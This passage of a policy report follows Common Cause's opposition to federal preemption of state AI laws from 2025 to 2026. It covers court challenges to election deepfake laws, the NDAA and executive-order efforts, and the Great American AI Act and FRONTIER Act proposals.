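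Winters argued more convincingly that even fifty different comprehensive laws would be a reason for Congress to write a national standard, not to stop everyone from legislating. CSIS reached a similar view, though it accepted that differing state laws on privacy and data breaches are a significant burden, especially for small firms. (Branch and Beller had cited data breach rules as variation that businesses manage without trouble.) But it found little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development, and thought preemption worthwhile only alongside a federal framework.

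Election deepfake laws do form a patchwork. Montana's restrictions apply for 60 days before an election and AB 2839's applied for 120, while Minnesota's period depends partly on the date of the nominating convention. Shapanka sees no consensus emerging. But the burden of complying with different rules falls mainly on national campaigns, their vendors and the platforms that carry their ads. A candidate for the Montana legislature has to follow only one state's rules. If the aim was to help American developers compete with China, suspending these laws would have done little to achieve it.

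### The deepfake laws in court

The courts, as well as preemption, threatened these laws. Mendez had already provisionally blocked AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, so Californians got little or no protection from it throughout the moratorium fight. He explained why in his final ruling in August 2025.

The plaintiffs were satirists, including Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Because AB 2839 singled out speech by its content, Mendez applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law was not the least restrictive means. It punished false content that might harm a candidate but not false content that might help one. It also went beyond fraud,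 because it did not require anyone to have relied on the falsehood or suffered an injury. Satirists could avoid liability only with a disclaimer, which Mendez thought would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, and HLLI notes that California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It gave large platforms 36 hours to respond to a user's report of a deepfake and 72 hours to remove content that met the law's test. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), Mendez ruled on Section 230 alone, reasoning that deciding what to remove or label is a publisher's work, and did not decide the free speech claims. X is a party to the case, but MediaPost describes the ruling the same way. In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the law, and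 the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The Washington Times (2026) reported in January that a federal judge had struck down a similar law in Hawaii, a ban on "materially deceptive" election media, in another case brought by the satire site the Babylon Bee.

Former Montana state senator Dan Bartel sent mailers with AI-made images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the lawyers who also represented Kohls, says the images symbolised the candidates' votes. The sponsor of Montana's election deepfake law maintained that it only required disclosure, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). On the eve of the August hearing, the state's election regulator conceded that the mailers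 were satire. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reported in September that the judge still ruled for Bartel's committee on First Amendment grounds. This is a worse sign for Common Cause than the California rulings, because it suggests that calling a law a disclosure rule may not save it.

Minnesota's deepfake law is still in force, but no court has yet upheld it on the merits. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask. X is also challenging the law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that in December 2025 a judge rejected X's Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it was likely to break the law.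 In September 2026 the state was trying to have the rest of X's case dismissed, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

These rulings weaken Common Cause's claim that the moratorium would have taken existing protection away from voters, but the moratorium could still have done harm. A state that loses in court can write a narrower law, and California has some reason to try because Mendez considered the state's interest compelling. Under the House text, a narrower law enforced through civil penalties might also have been unenforceable for ten years.

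Other AI laws have fared better so far. On 4 September 2026 a federal judge refused for the second time to block Minnesota's nudification ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). In California, Elon Musk's company xAI failed to get an injunction against AB 2013, which makes developers disclose what data they train their models on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. Both rulings are early, and later ones could reverse them. But California can still enforce AB 2013, one of the six laws that Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void.

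## What has Common Cause done about later attempts to override state AI laws?

Common Cause signed coalition letters against two later preemption attempts, one in November 2025 and one in June 2026. The national organisation signed these in its own name, though it had mostly left such letters to CITED during the moratorium fight. Congress dropped the first proposal, and the sponsors of the second narrowed it within weeks. In September 2026 Common Cause also signed a letter asking the Senate for binding federal safety standards that states could add to.

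### The defence bill

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that Republicans were again circulating preemption language in Congress. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. A senator who disliked the clause would have had to get it removed or vote against the whole bill. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the NDAA, so the drafters didn't need to present preemption as a budget measure.

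Demand Progress organised a letter against the plan, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), dated the same day. Its signers include Common Cause, California Common Cause and CITED, so one organisation supplied three of the names. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) puts the coalition at more than 250 organisations, compared with about 140 for the group's letters on the moratorium. Common Sense Media and Encode AI, which had led the children's coalition that summer, now signed with the other groups. The list was not very selective, though, since it includes a German IT company and the University of Essex.

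Much of the text came from the earlier letters, and the new material was mainly about procedure. The signers objected to "sneakily incorporating" preemption in an unrelated bill after the Senate had rejected it 99 to 1. They cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI and data security. They also pointed out that the Trump administration had told its own agencies to guard against harm from "high-impact" AI, the kind of system that many of the threatened state laws cover.

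The procedural objection was sound whatever the clause contained. The legal claims are harder to assess because the letter quotes no bill text. The signers also assume that preemption would remove nearly everything, but every version of the moratorium had exceptions. They note that attorneys general from all 50 states had warned Congress about AI's harm to children, but those officials had asked Congress to study the problem, which is different from opposing preemption. The letter does not mention elections, and the only deepfakes it mentions are sexual ones. Common Cause's own contribution was the petition on its website.

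The plan failed within three weeks. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He said Republicans were still looking at other places. The NDAA text released on 7 December had no preemption clause.

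### Trump's executive order

President Trump was also preparing an executive order to preempt state AI laws. A draft leaked on 20 November, and the White House then apparently paused it, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December, four days after the defence bill came out without preemption.

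The executive order gave federal agencies several ways to pressure states. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*, the attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary was to publish an evaluation of state laws that might conflict with the administration's goals, or with the First Amendment and other rights. The order also revived Cruz's idea of keeping broadband grants from states with AI laws, according to the news report *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself*. Finally, it called for agency action and federal legislation that could preempt state laws, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland explains in *Trump Executive Order targets “Excessive” state AI laws*.

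None of this voids a state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by order, and that Congress has not delegated any. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. An agency could override state law with its own rule only where Congress had given it that authority. A state could also challenge the broadband condition by arguing that the Senate considered the same condition in July and removed it.

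The order probably added little legal risk for election deepfake laws. They fit the description of laws that may conflict with the First Amendment, but satirists and X were already challenging them and had won several cases without federal help. Accountability laws were at greater risk from a new and well-funded opponent.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's 2025 AI safety law, promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce Trump's executive order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. The president of Connecticut's senate said his state would go ahead with broad regulation.

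But the administration could also stop a bill before it became a law that could be challenged in court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, sponsored a bill on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. The administration didn't need an executive order to send the letter, and the bill might have failed anyway. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

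Common Cause does not appear to have made a prominent public statement on the order. It presumably opposed the order, having signed the NDAA letter three weeks earlier, but Demand Progress and the Brennan Center made the public case against it.

The administration still needed Congress to enact a general ban, and on 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. Kilpatrick Townsend, another law firm, read it as displacing all state laws on the development or use of AI except generally applicable ones, such as those on fraud and consumer protection. Most election deepfake laws single out AI, so such legislation would probably have displaced them, along with Colorado's AI Act, which had still not taken effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

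Marsha Blackburn, who had led the amendment to strike the moratorium, was by then drafting her own preemption bill. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes her call for "one federal rulebook for AI". In 2025 she had objected to preempting the states before Congress had passed protections for children, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. House Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect the states' power to legislate.

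### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It was much harder to dismiss as a favor to the industry than earlier attempts. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would have preempted state and local laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. States could have kept generally applicable laws, common law remedies and laws on how people use or deploy AI.

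Unlike the moratorium, the draft put federal rules in place of some of the state laws it removed. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and hire licensed outside auditors. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

The sponsors argued that this would turn the best state laws into national ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as models. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standard alongside the Justice Department, so that Washington "isn't a single point of failure". The sponsors wanted to preempt AB 2013, California's law on training data, because it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The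 three-year limit was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject.

They also argued on political grounds that only a bill written by both parties would last, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual abilities in cybersecurity, prompted Trahan to join him.

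Common Cause and CITED joined more than 130 groups in opposing the draft on 18 June. California Common Cause did not sign separately. Demand Progress' announcement, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), names only seven signers, including Common Cause, which suggests that the organisers saw some value in its name.

Demand Progress' letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), concedes that parts of the draft were worth passing separately. Its main argument is that developing a model cannot be cleanly separated from deploying it. If a state forbids an AI system to help someone build a bioweapon, the company can comply only by training the model to refuse, and training is development. A company could therefore describe almost any rule on an AI system's behaviour as a rule on development. The signers cited California, where critics of AB 1064, a bill to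 protect children from chatbots, had complained that it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

They added that companies would not need to win such cases, because a state attorney general with a small budget might never bring one if it meant years of litigation against some of the richest companies in the world.

This is a good argument, and neutral analysts saw the same difficulty. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly safe, but a law requiring changes in training or testing before release would be harder to classify. But the letter goes too far in denying that the draft was narrower than earlier proposals. The Forum called it "far narrower" than the moratorium, which had covered much more than model development.

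Some of the letter's examples are also a stretch. It suggests that the draft threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act and state laws requiring self-driving cars to obey traffic rules. The first is largely about what people do with AI imitations, and the second sets conditions for putting a car on the road, so a state would have had a decent argument that both concern use. The signers were on firmer ground in complaining about weak federal replacements. The draft gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, where New York and Illinois allowed 72 hours. (It did shorten this to 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

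### Would it have reached election deepfakes?

The draft would probably not have overridden most state laws on election deepfakes. It left alone laws on how people use finished models, and a campaign that makes a fake video of its opponent is using one. California's disclosure rule for political ads and Minnesota's deepfake ban would have been safer than under the moratorium because they would not have had to pass a burden test. This is an inference from the draft's general wording, since the sponsors' lists do not mention election deepfake laws. A state law ordering AI companies to build models that cannot imitate candidates would have been more likely to be overridden.

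The draft did threaten watermarking rules, which CITED cared about and had made the basis of its AB 3211 in 2024. It would have partly preempted SB 942, a California law requiring AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Instead, a federal standards agency would have written voluntary guidelines. Yet the letter mentions these laws only in passing and does not mention elections.

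Common Cause's objection to preemption therefore goes well beyond its election work. In 2025 it complained that Congress would erase state laws and put nothing in their place. A year later it opposed a temporary and much narrower bar that came with federal rules. The letter leaves room for preemption if Congress first offers "far stronger protections than the state laws on each area it would erase", but few bills could meet that test, and if one did, Congress would have little reason to preempt state laws. Common Cause signed the letter with 130 others and may not agree with every sentence in it. It may have cared mostly about the principle that federal law should be a floor.

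### The FRONTIER Act splits the opposition

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found other opponents of the draft in industry, labour and civil society. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July the sponsors introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they still promised a single national standard in place of a patchwork, but only for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk.

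The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* says the bill left state authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection intact, which was a real concession. It also says that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill. Public Knowledge had negotiated the text with the sponsors. Election deepfake laws would almost certainly have survived, because they have nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the bill uses the term.

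Encode AI called the new bill "very much a step in the right direction" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Common Cause does not appear in it. One research group in the collection asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

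### Federal standards without preemption

By then Common Cause was asking for more federal regulation. On 16 September it signed a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which made three main requests:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluations of advanced models should be mandatory.
- Federal rules should be a floor, leaving states free to add their own.

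Only 20 organisations signed, so Common Cause's signature mattered more than it had among 250. Demand Progress's political arm and Public Knowledge both signed, although the two had taken different positions on Trahan's bill. The letter names no bill. It warns of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", a very different concern from the mailers and robocalls that first drew Common Cause into AI policy.

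The main proposals before Congress in December 2026 are closer to that position than any Common Cause had opposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One of the three is another revision of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. She released a summary of it on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

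Common Cause signed the September letter before any of the three proposals appeared in their current form, so its signature does not endorse any of them. The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of the letter's three requests because it has no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to meeting the letter's requests. It would have the government set the standards and put its own evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

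Congress still has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws, and it has little time left to do so this year. Bills not enacted by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.
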